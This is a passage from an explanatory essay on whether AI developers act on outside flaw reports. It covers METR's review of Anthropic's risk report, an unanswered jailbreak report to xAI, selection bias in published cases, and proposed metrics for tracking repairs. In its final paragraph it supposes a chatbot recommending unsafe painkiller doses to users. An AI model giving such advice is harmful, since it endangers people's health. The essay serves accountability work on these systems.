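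Anthropic questioned the test conditions, saying that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the website ordinary users see. If so, inactive safeguards can't explain most of the errors.

Outsiders can also find fault with what a company says about its models. In November 2026 METR published two assessments of Anthropic. For the first, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the second, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Readers can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other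 developers speed up too.

On 10 November, five days after the first assessment appeared, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The dates alone don't show that METR caused the statement. The threshold applies whether a company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. It may have reached that view before METR published anything. A correction to the August report that cited METR's review, or a dated record of how the company's assessment changed, would be much better evidence.

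### Why successes are easier to see

Companies announce successful fixes, but the reports they ignore rarely become public. Accounts of the GPT-4o rollback and of the fixes made after government testing came mostly from the developers. We know that xAI sent only an automated reply to one jailbreak report because the person who found the jailbreak wrote about it, and most people who get no reply don't publish anything about it.

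This can make a poor system look good. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 valid reports in a year and acts on 100 of them. It announces 20 of the fixes, and five of the people it ignored complain in public. Anyone who collected the published cases would find 20 successes and five failures, a success rate of 80%, although the developer acted on only 10% of the valid reports.

Published cases can also understate how often reports lead to fixes. A developer may fix hundreds of small faults without mentioning them, while one angry researcher gets a lot of attention. Without a full list of reports, nobody outside the company can tell whether the published cases overstate or understate the rate of fixes.

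The best remedy is to record each case before anyone knows how it will end. The FDA's quarterly list records signals this way, so Dhodapkar and colleagues could count the 91 that led to no action. An independent body could make the same kind of count possible for AI reports by logging them on arrival and publishing their outcomes. The total would then include even reports that the developer never answered.

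### Figures a developer could publish

A developer can show whether its reporting channel works without revealing dangerous flaws. Publishing totals would be enough for most purposes, provided the developer defined them in advance and kept the definitions the same.

| Figure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Received | All reports, by type of reporter and product, with duplicates shown separately | An easier form brings in more reports even if the model has not changed |
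| Confirmed | Flaws that staff reproduced, or accounts they judged credible | Staff can keep it low by running each prompt only once |
| New | Confirmed flaws that the developer did not already know about | Outsiders can't check it without seeing internal records |
| Repaired | Confirmed flaws with a repair that passed a test on withheld cases | Blocking only the reported examples could count as a repair |
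| Time to repair | Days from receiving a report to the first protection, and to a tested repair | Leaving out open cases makes the developer look faster |
| Recurrence | Repaired flaws that came back within a set period or in a later version | A developer that never retests will report none |
| Harm | How often the fault occurs in real conversations before and after the repair | A change in who uses the product can look like an effect of the repair |

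Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports between January and June. Staff merge the duplicates, which leaves 2,000 separate problems, and confirm 400 of them. By the end of December they have fixed 200, with a median repair time of 12 days, but 30 of those have come back.

Half of the 400 confirmed flaws still had no repair after at least six months, and only 170 (43%) had one that lasted. Yet the developer could truthfully announce 200 repairs with a median time of 12 days. To avoid misleading readers, it could publish the share of all confirmed flaws repaired within 30, 90 and 180 days.

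An outside auditor should also check a random sample of the 1,600 problems that staff did not confirm. If 20 out of a sample of 100 were real, the developer would probably have missed about 320 real problems, almost as many as it had confirmed. Without that check, the developer could improve its repair rate just by rejecting more reports.

The number of flaws that were new to the developer helps to show whether reports cause action. If the developer already knew about 350 of the 400 flaws, the reports may have changed its priorities but revealed few new flaws. The developer could also record, for each fix, whether work had started before the report arrived. Such a record would have settled much of the uncertainty about RADAR and *Actionable Auditing*.

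An AI developer can test whether a repair reduces harm by releasing it gradually and choosing at random which users get it first. Drug regulators can rarely do this because they usually warn every doctor at once, so Morrow and colleagues had to use other countries for comparison. If a chatbot recommended two unsafe painkiller doses per 1,000 relevant conversations to users with the repair and ten to everyone else, the repair would almost certainly be responsible, as long as there were enough conversations. Finding out how many overdoses the repair prevented would take evidence from outside the chatbot, such as hospital records or interviews with users.
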